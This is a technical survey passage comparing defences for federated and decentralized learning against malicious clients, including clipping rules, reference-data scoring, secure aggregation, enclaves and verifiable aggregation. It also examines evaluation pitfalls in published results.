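Gaucher and colleagues point out that the threshold in the proof requires the variance of the honest clients' noise as well as their identities. The experiments can't fix this, because He and colleagues recommend a different threshold for practical use, which no theory supports. A client adds neighbours, nearest first, until their total weight, including its own, reaches $1 - \delta_{\max}$, and sets $\tau^2$ to the weighted sum of their squared distances. This needs only a bound on the malicious weight. In the example, it gives $\tau = \sqrt{4/6} \approx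 0.82$, whichever neighbour is malicious.

He and colleagues describe this threshold as slightly smaller than the theoretical one, but if the chosen neighbours are the honest ones and the bound is exact, it is the theoretical threshold multiplied by $\sqrt{\delta_i}$, or about 0.41 in the example. Researchers disagree about whether this matters. He and colleagues found that fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 10 all gave similar accuracy on MNIST, while Gaucher and colleagues call the threshold a very sensitive parameter. The MNIST test doesn't settle the question, because it had only ten honest clients, two malicious ones and three kinds of attack.

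Gaucher and colleagues propose EdgeClippedGossip, which has two ways of setting the clipping threshold. In the local version, each client clips twice as many neighbours as it has malicious ones, so with one malicious neighbour the threshold is the second-largest distance, which is 1 in the example.

| Threshold | What the client must know | Distant neighbour malicious | Distant neighbour honest |
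|---|---|---|---|
| ClippedGossip, in the proof | Which neighbours are honest, and their spread | 2 | 10.1 |
| ClippedGossip, in practice | A bound on the malicious weight | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| EdgeClippedGossip, local | A bound on the number of malicious neighbours | 1 | 1 |

The computable thresholds reduce accuracy somewhat when the distant neighbour is honest. Under the local rule, that neighbour's influence falls from 1.67 to 0.17, so information from unusual clients spreads more slowly.

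A bound that is too high preserves the local rule's guarantee if the network is well enough connected for it, but it reduces accuracy even when nobody attacks. If a client with five neighbours assumes that three are malicious, it would have to clip six, so the rule sets the threshold to zero and the client ignores all its neighbours.

The other version of EdgeClippedGossip uses one threshold for the whole network. Every pair of neighbours then clips equally, so the overall average doesn't change when nobody attacks. But all the clients have to agree on the threshold, and they may never reach the same model. Suppose one honest client holds 1 and all the others hold or send 0. Only the links to that client connect different values. If the malicious clients have more links than that client has honest neighbours, the rule has to clip all of that client's links to zero, so its value never changes.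 The guarantee also requires more than 108 honest clients to tolerate three malicious ones in a large, fully connected model-sharing network.

The local rule brings all honest clients to the same value, and in a fully connected network it tolerates up to a fifth of clients being malicious. However, Gaucher and colleagues prove this only for averaging fixed values. Clients can calculate the rule's threshold, unlike ClippedGossip's, but the rule lacks ClippedGossip's guarantee for training.

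A later paper recovers that guarantee. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, extend the local rule to unequal weights and call it CS₊. Each client sets its threshold at the largest distance for which the neighbours at least that far away have a total weight of $2b$, where $b$ bounds the malicious weight around any honest client. The rule is provably robust if

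$$4b < \mu ,$$

where $\mu$, the algebraic connectivity, measures how hard it is to split the network of honest clients. No algorithm can guarantee robustness for every network with a given $\mu$ once $2b \ge \mu$. If all clients are linked with equal weights, these limits correspond to a fifth and a third of clients being malicious.

The same analysis shows that ClippedGossip gained little from its oracle. Its threshold requires $8b < \mu$, which allows only a ninth of clients to be malicious in a fully connected network. CS₊ tolerates more malicious clients with less information. A better oracle threshold would reach the limit of a third, so knowing who is honest can still help. When training on non-IID data, both methods leave an error that grows with the malicious weight and with the differences between honest clients.

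A client needs only $b$ to run CS₊. Checking that the guarantee applies is harder, because $\mu$ depends on which clients are malicious and where they are in the network. An operator who designs the network can add links to raise $\mu$, but adding links to clients that turn out to be malicious also raises $b$.

Gaucher and colleagues also tested CS₊ on MNIST with non-IID data and a new attack that finds the network's weakest connection and pushes the clients on either side apart. CS₊ was highly resilient, but the attack disrupted both ClippedGossip, run with its practical threshold, and a version that drops distant models instead of clipping them.

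### Each client's own data as the reference

A client's own data are clean if the client is honest, and it doesn't have to share them with anyone. UBAR, the method of Guo and colleagues, uses them in two stages:

1. The client shortlists the neighbours whose models are closest to its own. The length of the list is the assumed number of honest neighbours.
2. It measures the loss of each shortlisted model on a random sample of its own data, and averages the models that do at least as well as its own.

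The first stage takes little computation and removes crude attacks. The second is meant to catch malicious models that are close to honest ones. According to *Basil* (2021), if no model passes, UBAR falls back on a single neighbour's model, which He and colleagues describe as the one with the lowest loss. A client whose neighbours are all malicious therefore always accepts a malicious model.

Guo and colleagues say UBAR withstands any number of malicious clients, but they assume that the data is IID and that each client knows what share of its neighbours is honest. With non-IID data, a client's own examples are a biased reference set. A neighbour that has learned other classes may have a higher loss on the client's data than the client's own model, even if the client should learn from that neighbour.

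He and colleagues tested this with the two groups of ten clients joined by a single link. One group had the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9, and there were no malicious clients. Under UBAR, the trimmed mean and another median-based rule, the first group's model reached only 50% accuracy because the client at the link discarded the only model that came from the other side. ClippedGossip, with a fixed threshold, did about as well as plain gossip averaging because clipping let a little information through in every round, which added up over 900 rounds.

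ClippedGossip can also work without an honest majority, because each client measures distances from its own model. In another test, five honest clients formed a ring with 11 malicious ones attached, so that one honest client had mostly malicious neighbours. ClippedGossip still worked, while the trimmed mean failed. However, all the honest clients had IID data, which makes a client's own model an unusually good reference.

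### Each client's own model as the reference

BALANCE, the method proposed by Fang and colleagues, is simpler than UBAR and needs no count of malicious neighbours. In round $t$ of $T$, client $i$ accepts a neighbour's model $w_j$ only if

$$\|w_i - w_j\| \le r\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \|w_i\| .$$

The client then averages the accepted models and moves its own model part of the way towards that average. In the experiments, $r$ was 0.3, $\kappa$ was 1 and the client moved its model halfway. The largest accepted difference therefore shrank from 30% of the model's length to 11%, because honest models are expected to grow more alike during training.

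The main MNIST test used the 20 clients described earlier, four of them malicious. The table gives the highest error among the honest clients, both without an attack and under the most damaging of seven attacks. One of the seven was an adaptive attack designed with full knowledge of BALANCE.

| Rule | 80% of a client's data from one digit | Only three digits per client |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.10 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.91 |
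| Krum | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.46 / 0.91 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.11 / 0.87 | 0.17 / 0.83 |
| Median | 0.14 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.89 |
| UBAR | 0.14 / 0.90 | 0.42 / 0.91 |
| BALANCE | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.14 |

Training alone gave an error of 0.29 in the first setting. Every rule except BALANCE had a higher error under its worst attack, even though Krum, the trimmed mean and UBAR were given the true share of malicious neighbours. In the second setting, a client training alone would misclassify at least about 70% of the test images, because it never sees seven of the ten digits. UBAR's error of 0.42 without an attack is therefore lower than the error from training alone.

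BALANCE also did well on naturally non-IID data. On activity recordings from 30 smartphone users, its error never exceeded 0.05, while the trimmed mean and the median reached 0.17.

Fang and colleagues also report failures of FLTrust and of self-centred clipping, an earlier name for ClippedGossip, but their versions differ from the originals. Their FLTrust compares whole models instead of updates. Models that started from the same point can have a positive cosine similarity even if their latest updates point in opposite directions. Their description of self-centred clipping limits the length of a neighbour's model, while ClippedGossip limits its distance from the client's own model. The version they describe would therefore leave a reversed model of normal length unchanged, while ClippedGossip would clip it.

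BALANCE's convergence theorems add little support. They assume IID data, so each client's gradients are correct on average and the client could approach the right model by training alone. The bounds are smallest when $r$ approaches zero and the client accepts almost no neighbours. The theorems limit the harm neighbours can do, but they don't show that cooperating helps.

Even that limit is loose. For a strongly convex loss, the bound on the remaining error includes the term

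$$\frac{2r\rho\psi(1-\alpha)}{\mu\eta} ,$$

where $\rho$ and $\psi$ are the greatest lengths of an honest client's gradient and model, $\alpha$ is the weight on the client's own model, $\eta$ is the step size and $\mu$ is now the smallest curvature of the loss. Strong convexity and the limit on gradients already imply that the error can't exceed $\rho^2/(2\mu)$. The theorem improves on this only if

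$$r\psi(1-\alpha) < \frac{\eta\rho}{4} ,$$

so the most that neighbours can move the model in a round has to be less than a quarter of the longest training step. In the experiments, neighbours could move it by up to 15% of its length in the first round.

The acceptance test has to be loose enough to admit honest clients with different data, so attackers can submit malicious models that stay within the same limit. If the test is too strict, clients reject honest neighbours. Fang and colleagues found that error rose when the limit shrank too quickly. BALANCE also drops distant models completely, as UBAR does, so in a network like the two groups He and colleagues describe, it could block the only link between clients with different data.

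### A dataset that clients maintain together

Clients could instead agree on a common reference set. In *ROBY*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a "consensus dataset" that changes during training and lets clients apply existing robust rules without a server. They report substantially better robustness and privacy than with server-based methods.

A common reference set addresses two weaknesses of private references. Clients that test a model on the same examples get the same result, so they can agree on which models to reject. The set can also cover classes that some clients lack. In the two-group network, for example, a set with all ten digits would show the first group that the other group's model can classify digits missing from the first group's data.

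Deciding what goes into the shared set is difficult. If every client contributes equally and 20% of clients are malicious, the malicious clients supply 20% of the examples, and they can concentrate those on one rare class. If the clients vote on each example, they need an honest majority again. Malicious clients can also read the shared set and tailor their models to it, whereas a client that uses its own data can keep that data private. Updating the set makes this tailoring harder only if the new examples arrive after clients have committed to their models, and every update gives attackers another chance to add bad data.

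## Costs in computation and in the privacy of updates

A server that scores updates has to run a computation for every client and see each client's individual update. Most systems can handle the computation. Seeing individual updates is the more serious problem, because an update can reveal the private data it was computed from, and the cryptography that would hide the update also prevents the server from scoring it.

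### The server's work in each round

Suppose 1,000 clients respond in a round and the server holds 100 reference examples. Loss scoring, as in Zeno, runs the 100 examples through 1,000 models, for a total of 100,000 forward evaluations. Comparing the updates with a reference update, as in FLTrust, takes one short training run and 1,000 inner products, plus a similar amount of work to measure the updates' lengths and add up the results.

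In a fully connected network with $d$ parameters, one forward evaluation and one inner product each take about $d$ multiplications. Loss scoring therefore takes about $100{,}000d$ multiplications and comparison about $3{,}300d$. For a model with 1.6 million parameters, that is about 160 billion multiplications for loss scoring and 5 billion for comparison.

Convolutional networks widen the gap between loss scoring and comparison because they apply the same parameters at many places in an image. ResNet-18, a common image model, has about 11 million parameters but needs roughly 550 million multiplications to process one small CIFAR-10 image. Loss scoring then takes about 55 trillion multiplications. Comparison takes about 0.2 trillion, most of them in the training run. A graphics processor that performs 10 trillion multiplications per second would still finish the loss scoring in about six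 seconds, so both methods are feasible for a model of this size.

Comparison also lets the server compute its reference update while the clients are still training, whereas loss scoring can't start until their updates arrive. FLTrust can add each update to a running total as soon as the update is scored, then delete it. Zeno has to rank the updates before it can average any of them, so the server has to store them in the meantime, and 1,000 updates with 1.6 million parameters each take up 6.4 GB at four bytes per parameter.

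Rules without reference data don't necessarily need less computation. In the RFLPA paper, Mai and colleagues list FLTrust's computation as growing with the number of clients and Krum's as growing with the square of that number. With 1,000 clients, Krum needs 499,500 distances between pairs of updates, which take about five times as many multiplications as loss scoring in a fully connected network.

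### Why secure aggregation blocks scoring

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any individual update. In a simple version, two clients agree on a secret random number, say 40. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Updates of 3 and 5 reach the server as 43 and −35. Neither number on its own reveals the client's update, but the two still add up to 8.

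Hiding individual updates protects clients well. Mai and colleagues ran an attack that tries to rebuild training images from CIFAR-10 updates and measured how closely the results matched the originals by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means closer. The ratio was 36.5 when the attacker saw a single update and 11.3 when the attacker saw only the combined update from their secure system.

But a server that receives only 43 and −35 can't test either update on its reference data or measure its angle to a reference update. If one of the clients had sent −10,000, the server would detect an abnormal total but couldn't identify which client to exclude. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum have the same problem, since they also need individual values.

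### How RFLPA computes trust scores

RFLPA avoids this by using secret sharing, which lets the clients do the scoring on data that none of them can read. To share the number 7, a client picks a random slope, say 3, and forms the line $7 + 3x$. It gives one helper the line's height at $x = 1$, which is 10, and another the height at $x = 2$, which is 13. Two points determine a line, so the helpers could recover the 7 together but not separately. If another client shares the number 5 with a slope of −1, the helpers receive 4 and 3. Each helper adds its two shares, and the results, 14 and 16, lie on a line whose height at $x = 0$ is 12, the sum of the two secrets.

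Helpers can therefore add numbers they can't see. They can also multiply them, although the product of two lines is a curve, which takes more shares to recover. RFLPA uses higher-degree polynomials, works modulo a large prime so that too few shares reveal nothing, and packs several numbers into each polynomial to save bandwidth. A round works as follows:

1. The server trains on its reference data. It sends the clients the current model, the length of the reference update $g_0$ and secret shares of $g_0$.
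2. Each client trains, rescales its own update to the length of $g_0$, and splits the result into encrypted shares, one for each other client. The server passes these on but can't read them.
3. Each client multiplies its shares of every update by its shares of $g_0$, and also by themselves. This gives shares of partial sums for the inner products and squared lengths. Partial sums would reveal more about an update than its score does, so the clients share them among themselves again and add them up to one total.
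4. The server collects the shares of these totals and recovers one inner product and one squared length per client. It checks that no update is longer than $g_0$, computes the trust scores and announces them.
5. Each client uses the scores to form a weighted sum of the shares it holds. From these sums the server recovers the combined update.

Inner products suit this approach because they consist only of additions and multiplications. Loss scoring would require far more computation, because the clients would have to run whole neural networks on shared parameters.

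### RFLPA's overheads and its new trust assumptions

Mai and colleagues measured computation time with a 1.6-million-parameter MNIST model on a 16-core machine with 64 GB of memory and an A6000 graphics card. The table gives minutes per round for RFLPA and for BREA, an earlier protocol that uses secret sharing to compare updates with each other.

| Clients per round | RFLPA, each client | RFLPA, server | BREA, each client | BREA, server |
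|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 44.7 | 75.9 |
| 200 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 101.4 | 145.3 |
| 300 | 24.5 | 15.0 | 182.3 | 217.0 |
| 400 | 42.6 | 26.5 | 294.3 | 287.2 |

Three systems that compute on encrypted updates each needed at least 30 hours of server time per round with 100 clients. RFLPA is much faster, but it moves a lot of work to the clients. Their computing time grows almost with the square of the number of clients, and it would be longer on a phone than on the test machine.

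Each client also sends and receives about 82.5 MB per round, however many others take part. All of this traffic passes through the server, about 8 GB per round with 100 clients. Plain federated learning would need about 13 MB per client for the same model at four bytes per parameter.

When Mai and colleagues put Krum into the same system, the computation time for 100 clients rose to 13.6 minutes per client and 31.8 minutes for the server. A reference update therefore saves even more time with cryptography than without it.

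Clients have to trust a third party that hands out the keys for signing messages, and they have to trust that few other clients collude. In the main tests, with 100 clients per round, the settings tolerate up to 30 clients pooling their shares to try to uncover another client's update.

Malicious clients can also send wrong shares. The server can correct $E$ wrong shares when $S$ others are missing if

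$$S + 2E + k + 1 \le n ,$$

where $n$ is the number of clients and $k$ is the degree of the polynomial. With $n = 100$ and $k = 40$, as in the tests, it can correct 29 wrong shares, or 19 if 20 clients drop out. The limit is probably lower during the multiplication step, which doubles the degree. No choice of settings allows half of the clients to send wrong shares. FLTrust's scores can remain useful with a malicious majority, but RFLPA needs honest clients to compute them, so it gives up one of the main reasons for collecting reference data. The experiments don't show this because their attackers sent bad updates but handled the shares correctly.

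RFLPA protects updates from a curious server that follows the protocol, but a dishonest server is a further risk. Mai and colleagues prove that the server learns nothing beyond the trust scores and the combined update, but the protocol doesn't have clients check the announced scores. A server could announce a score of 1 for one client and 0 for all the others, and the "combined" update would then be that client's own. Clients could prevent this by recovering the scores themselves from the shares, which would add little traffic.

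### Scoring inside secure hardware

The server can instead score updates inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Clients encrypt their updates for the enclave, which decrypts them, runs the aggregation rule and releases only the result. The enclave runs ordinary code, so it could also hold the reference data and use loss scoring.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DIST-FL* that one enclave isn't enough to keep clients' updates private. The server's owner can't look inside the enclave but controls which messages reach it and can restart it from an earlier saved state. Suppose four clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 3.0, and the enclave releases their average, 1.5. The owner restarts the round, blocks the fourth client and gets an average of 1.0. The owner can then calculate the fourth update as $4 \times 1.5 - 3 \times 1.0 = 3.0$. If the enclave uses Krum instead of averaging,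 the owner doesn't need to subtract, because Krum's output is always one client's complete update.

The owner can also block clients to spoil the model. When Wu and colleagues blocked clients that held pictures of trucks, a model trained with a single enclave recognised only 12.5% of trucks, compared with 84.0% for a model trained with their own system, DIST-FL.

DIST-FL spreads the work over $2f + 1$ servers with enclaves, of which at most $f$ may be malicious. One server leads each round and publishes a list of the updates it has received. It can't aggregate until $f + 1$ servers, including itself, have supplied any missing updates or confirmed that they have none to add. At least one of these servers is honest, so the leader can't quietly drop a client. The servers also record each round's result in a shared log that nobody can rewrite, so no server can rerun the round from an old state.

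Clients have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the enclave's code, and the honesty of most of the servers. Relying on an honest majority offers little protection if one company runs all the servers. Wu and colleagues leave out side-channel attacks, which infer an enclave's contents from signals such as timing.

Wu and colleagues tested DIST-FL on 50 cloud machines with Intel SGX enclaves in three cities, simulating up to 3,400 clients with at most 50 per round. DIST-FL took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84% accuracy, compared with 1,210 seconds for a single enclave. A purely cryptographic alternative had reached only 39% after 2,097 seconds, although it was slightly faster than DIST-FL on the smallest model. The tests don't include an ordinary server without an enclave, so they don't show how much the secure hardware slows training in total.

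Coordination between the servers takes most of the extra time. Clients do no extra training, but each client has to send its update to every server to ensure the update is counted, because it has no way to identify the honest servers. With three servers, this triples the client's upload.

### Proving that the server aggregated correctly

Even a server that is allowed to see every update could cheat when it combines them. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to let outsiders check the server's work. These proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

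Each client rescales its update to a standard length and publishes a commitment to the result. The commitment hides the rescaled update and prevents later changes to it. The client also commits to the original length. The server receives the updates themselves and stops if any has the wrong length. Otherwise it averages them, drops every update whose cosine with this average is below a threshold, and averages the rest at their original lengths. Finally, it proves that it used every committed update and followed these steps. The proof doesn't reveal which clients the server dropped or how many.

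Lesaignoux and colleagues chose this rule because it takes little computation to prove. The median requires sorting the values of every parameter, and proving a comparison always takes the maximum possible work, since a shortcut could reveal something about the numbers. Their rule did well in tests on three datasets with 10% to 40% malicious clients. Its accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points below that of plain averaging without an attack. The gap was 2.8 points for the median, 4.1 for Krum, and 1.8 for an earlier version of the rule that is impractical to prove.

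For a model with a million parameters, the server needs about two and a half minutes to produce the proof for 100 clients and 30 minutes for 1,000. Checking the proof takes about one and a half minutes for 100 clients and 14 minutes for 1,000. These times are estimates from a calculator and assume a large cloud server. If the server might collude with a client to accept an overlong update, every client also has to prove that its update has the right length, which takes about another two and a half minutes.

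This system doesn't hide updates from the server, so it solves a different problem from RFLPA. It assumes that there is a public record nobody can alter and that at most half of the clients are malicious. A similar proof for FLTrust could show that the server compared every client's update with the same reference update, but not that the reference data were clean.

### Separate models for separate groups

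*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a system from Delft University of Technology, is designed to keep updates confidential without reference data or an honest majority of clients. The earlier example with two equal camps showed that no rule can always pick the right camp. MUDGUARD avoids this choice by sorting clients into groups with similar updates and giving each group its own model.

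Each client adds noise to its update, partly removes it, and keeps only the sign of each parameter. It splits the signs into shares for several servers. Without seeing any signs, the servers count how often each pair of clients disagrees. Two clients that disagree on three of ten signs have a similarity of $(10 - 2 \times 3)/10 = 0.4$. The servers find which clients have similar patterns of agreement, reveal only these matches, and add up the updates within each group. Clients use published hashes, short fingerprints of the updates, to check the sum.

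On MNIST with 60% of clients malicious, honest clients' models reached 95.2% to 97.9% accuracy, depending on the attack, compared with 97.7% when only honest clients took part in training. One backdoor attack was harder to stop and succeeded up to 9.3% of the time when 90% of clients were malicious.

This works well if the clients are hospitals that will each use the model they receive. An operator that wants to release one model still has to decide which group is honest, and a few clean examples may be the only way to tell. Wang and colleagues also don't guarantee that all honest clients end up in the same group, so a hospital with unusual patients may train with few partners or none.

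MUDGUARD requires more than two servers, fewer than half of them malicious, so it replaces trust in most clients with trust in most servers. A plain round with ResNet-18 took about 24 seconds and 758 MB of traffic, while MUDGUARD took 48 seconds and 5,909 MB. Almost all of the extra time and traffic was on the servers and came from guarding against malicious ones. If the servers may be curious but follow the protocol, MUDGUARD adds only about 1.3 seconds and 35 MB. These figures cover server cryptography and client training, so they may leave out the clients' work of splitting and hashing updates.

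### Costs without an attack

The server can't know which rounds an attacker will target, so it has to run scoring and cryptography in every round. At RFLPA's speed with 100 clients, this would add about 84 hours to training over 500 rounds if the clients' and server's steps don't overlap. Proofs for 1,000 clients and a million parameters would occupy the server for more than ten days.

Accuracy can also fall even when every client is honest. Without an attack, RFLPA reached 96% on MNIST, 84% on Fashion-MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98%, 88% and 76% for plain averaging. Mai and colleagues didn't test plain FLTrust, so the loss may come from the scoring rule rather than the cryptography. An optional version of Lesaignoux and colleagues' provable rule sets its threshold at the average cosine. Some clients fall below the average unless all the cosines are equal, so this version drops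 honest clients in almost every round. They offer an extra test that keeps every client when the updates don't form two distinct groups.

The server can postpone some of this work by using a combined update immediately and publishing the proof later, but auditors may then discover cheating only after many more rounds. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar delay for DIST-FL's checks, but warn that it leaves clients' updates exposed in the meantime. RFLPA and MUDGUARD can't postpone their cryptography, because the server has no combined update until it is finished.

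## Testing a defence that assumes a trusted reference

An operator should find out whether a defence works before adopting it. Published results often can't show this, because researchers usually test defences in simulations where they control both the attackers and the reference data, and their choices can easily favour the defence. Khan and colleagues examined the experimental methods in 50 defence papers and identified six pitfalls.

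| Pitfall | How common | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% use only MNIST | Attacks do little damage on MNIST even when the defence is weak |
| IID client data | About 50% | Honest updates resemble each other, so malicious ones stand out |
| One training step per round | About 40% | Training takes more rounds, which gives attackers more time |
| Small systems | Only 24% test a cross-device system | A defence may need records of past updates that phones can't supply |
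| Simple attacks | About 40% | The defence may fail against an attacker who knows how it works |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% report results for each client | Harm to some clients stays hidden |

Khan and colleagues then retested three defences, none of which uses reference data, and found that the results depended heavily on these choices. With 20% of clients malicious, an attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points on MNIST, but by up to 50 on CIFAR-10. FLDetector, which removes clients whose updates differ from a prediction based on past rounds, detected every malicious client on slightly altered versions of MNIST and none on altered versions of FEMNIST.

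The way a researcher simulates non-IID data can affect how much accuracy a defence loses under attack. In one common method, each client favours one class, and all clients that favour the same class hold similar data. Another method draws each client's class shares at random, so clients differ much more. On Fashion-MNIST with strong skew, the trimmed mean's accuracy fell from 84% to 75% under attack with the first method and from 86% to 59% with the second. Cao and colleagues used the first, easier method to test FLTrust.

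A test that avoids these pitfalls and also examines the reference data could go in this order:

1. Fix a threat that the real system could face.
2. Run four baselines: plain averaging with and without the attack, a model trained on the reference data alone, and a robust rule that uses no reference data.
3. Take the reference data from a realistic source, and vary their size, bias and contamination.
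4. Attack the defence with full knowledge of how it works.
5. Report accuracy for each class and each client, over several runs.

### Fixing the threat

The share of malicious clients in a test should match the real system, and for phones it is probably far below the 20% usually tested. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on text from about 342,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round. Plain averaging lost no accuracy when fewer than 2% of users were malicious. It lost a lot at 20%, but an attacker would have to compromise more than 60,000 users to reach that share.

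The share of malicious clients can also be a poor measure of an attack's strength. Perifanis and Pavlidis had malicious clients relabel sketches of circles as doughnuts. With three of ten clients malicious, the model trained by plain averaging labelled 12.6% of circles as doughnuts. With five malicious, the figure was 0.6%, the same as with none. The three clients held 64% of the circle sketches used for training, while the five held 21%. A test should therefore specify which data the malicious clients hold and try several sets of malicious clients.

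How often clients take part matters too. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, reports that realistic participation exposes previously unnoticed failures in leading defences.

### What the baselines rule out

Plain averaging without an attack gives the accuracy that the defence should preserve. If the defence scores lower than this when every client is honest, the operator loses accuracy even if nobody ever attacks.

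Running plain averaging with and without the attack shows whether the attack does any damage. In *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026), 20% of clients trained on Fashion-MNIST images with wrong labels. Plain averaging reached 89.4% accuracy under this attack and 88.9% without it. Since the attack did not lower accuracy, FLTrust's 88.1% under the same attack doesn't show that it protected the model.

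Comparing the defended model with one trained on the reference data alone shows whether the clients contribute anything. If training starts from an existing model, as in the sketch experiment, that model's accuracy is another baseline. Defences without reference data need similar checks. FedRecover, the third defence that Khan and colleagues retested, repairs a model after an attack. In one case it reached about 76% accuracy, while training again with the honest clients reached about 80% with the same amount of communication.

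Comparing the defence with a robust rule that uses no reference data shows whether the reference data are worth collecting. That rule should get only the information the operator would have, such as a rough bound on the number of malicious clients. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest comparison of this kind in *SoK*. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID data and two training methods, in 2,040 settings in total. The table gives averages for some of the rules. Most of the targeted attacks are backdoors.

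| Rule | Accuracy when attackers alter updates, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| MultiKrum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

FLTrust had the highest accuracy of all 17 defences when attackers altered updates, and adding more attackers hardly reduced it. On MNIST its average accuracy fell by about one percentage point when the share of attackers rose from 10% to 48%. But it did little against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. MultiKrum did far better there without reference data, as did FLAME, which groups updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise. FLTrust had done far better in Cao and colleagues' backdoor test, probably in large part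 because that attack relied on very long updates, which FLTrust shortens.

The averages also make every defence look safer than it is. If accuracy is 95% under seven attacks and 10% under an eighth, the average is 84%, but a capable attacker would choose the eighth. An operator should therefore judge a defence by its worst result. Even the worst result could overstate FLTrust's robustness here, because Zhang and colleagues included no attack designed to defeat it.

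### FoggyTrust and the missing comparisons

FoggyTrust is for clients that fall into groups with similar data. Each group has a local server that runs FLTrust with its own reference data. A central server then combines the groups' results, either by plain averaging or by one of two methods meant for non-IID data. In the main experiments, Rassou and Gonzalez sorted 100 clients into ten groups by each client's most common class and made 20 of the clients malicious. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

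| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, plain averaging of groups | Best version of FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| Wrong labels | 52.8% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Designed for Krum | 32.1% | 48.4% | 49.6% |
| Designed for the trimmed mean | 32.6% | 51.7% | 52.3% |
| Very long updates | 50.4% | 52.1% | 55.6% |

FoggyTrust did much better than FLTrust against the attacks designed for Krum and the trimmed mean, but every version did worse when clients trained on wrong labels. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that scoring only ten clients at a time leaves less room for error. But small groups are also easier for attackers to take over. If 20 attackers are spread at random over the ten groups, they have about a 24% chance of making up at least half of some group. Attackers who could choose their groups could fill two completely, and the central server doesn't score the groups'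 results.

FoggyTrust also had ten times as much reference data in the comparison, because each of its ten groups had 100 examples and FLTrust had 100 in total. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the ten groups, FoggyTrust's accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%, below the 95.2% that FLTrust had reached with the same total. Testing FLTrust with 1,000 examples would have shown how much of FoggyTrust's advantage came from the extra data.

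The CIFAR-10 results don't include plain averaging or any rule without reference data. An experiment with photographs from safari cameras shows why such comparisons are needed. Plain averaging was the most accurate method there without an attack, with wrong labels and under the attack designed for the trimmed mean. The trimmed-mean attack lowered FLTrust's accuracy from 63.8% to 43.0% and FoggyTrust's from 64.6% to 60.3%. Without plain averaging in the comparison, FoggyTrust would look like a success, although an operator would have done better with no defence. Rassou and Gonzalez point to differences within each group, such as weather, lighting and camera position, which make trust scores less reliable. They trained for only 200 rounds, so longer training might change the ranking.

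### Choosing the reference data for a test

Cao and colleagues drew FLTrust's reference data from the clients' own clean data. Rassou and Gonzalez go further by giving each group's reference data the same class bias as the group's clients. The simulated server therefore has the clients' exact class mixture, which a real operator would have to estimate. Zhang and colleagues credit FLTrust's good results partly to a server model trained on the same distribution as the clients' data. Such experiments test FLTrust only when its trust assumption is true. *KeTS* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, describes FLTrust as vulnerable for this reason when clients' data are highly non-IID.

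A fairer test would take the reference data from the source the operator expects to use, such as a public dataset or another hospital. The reference data should share no examples with the clients' data or the test data. The researcher should choose the defence's settings without using the test data or information about which clients are malicious.

In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) partly test one such defence, FLTrust, on models that detect network attacks from traffic records. The server has at least 1,024 reference examples that no client holds, and two of ten clients are malicious. On one dataset, a strong backdoor succeeded 95% of the time under plain averaging and 93% under FLTrust. On another, FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 58.6%.

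The result also depended on the size of the trigger, the change to an input that activates the backdoor. With a small trigger, FLTrust cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 23%, but with large ones no defence helped. A test with only one trigger size could therefore suggest either that FLTrust helps or that it doesn't. Tusar and Sazid also found that, with their own defence, RepGuard, the success rate fell from 49% to 12% if the server knew the attacker's exact trigger. They argue that earlier defences of this kind owed their near-perfect results to such knowledge, which a real server wouldn't have.

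These results don't show how much difference the separate reference data made, because Tusar and Sazid didn't repeat the test with overlapping data. They also assumed that the reference data were clean, as did Rassou and Gonzalez and Zhang and colleagues. An operator would need to vary three properties:

- **Size.** The test should cover the range that the operator could afford, with a new reference-only baseline at each size.
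- **Bias.** The test should favour different classes in turn and leave some out. Each level needs runs with attacks, because FLTrust often lost its protection before its accuracy without an attack fell much.
- **Contamination.** The test should include a few wrong labels scattered at random, the same number concentrated in one rare class, and bad examples planted to help malicious clients.

Three levels of each property give 27 combinations. Running each combination six times without an attack and six times with each of four attacks takes 810 runs. Changing one property at a time takes only seven combinations and 210 runs, but it misses problems that arise only when several properties change together. The operator should therefore add the combination it most expects in practice, such as a small reference set with one class missing.

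### Attacks that take the defence into account

FLTrust has performed fairly well against newer attacks that don't target it. *XFED* made 20% of clients malicious in eight combinations of dataset, model and system size, and tested several attacks that keep altered updates within a plausible range. FLTrust never lost more than 12.3 percentage points. MultiKrum lost up to 22.6, and four other defences, including FLAME, lost about 80 on MNIST. *XFED* therefore recommends FLTrust to operators who can collect clean reference data. But the paper's main tests used reference data with little bias and mostly IID client data, and included no attack designed for FLTrust.

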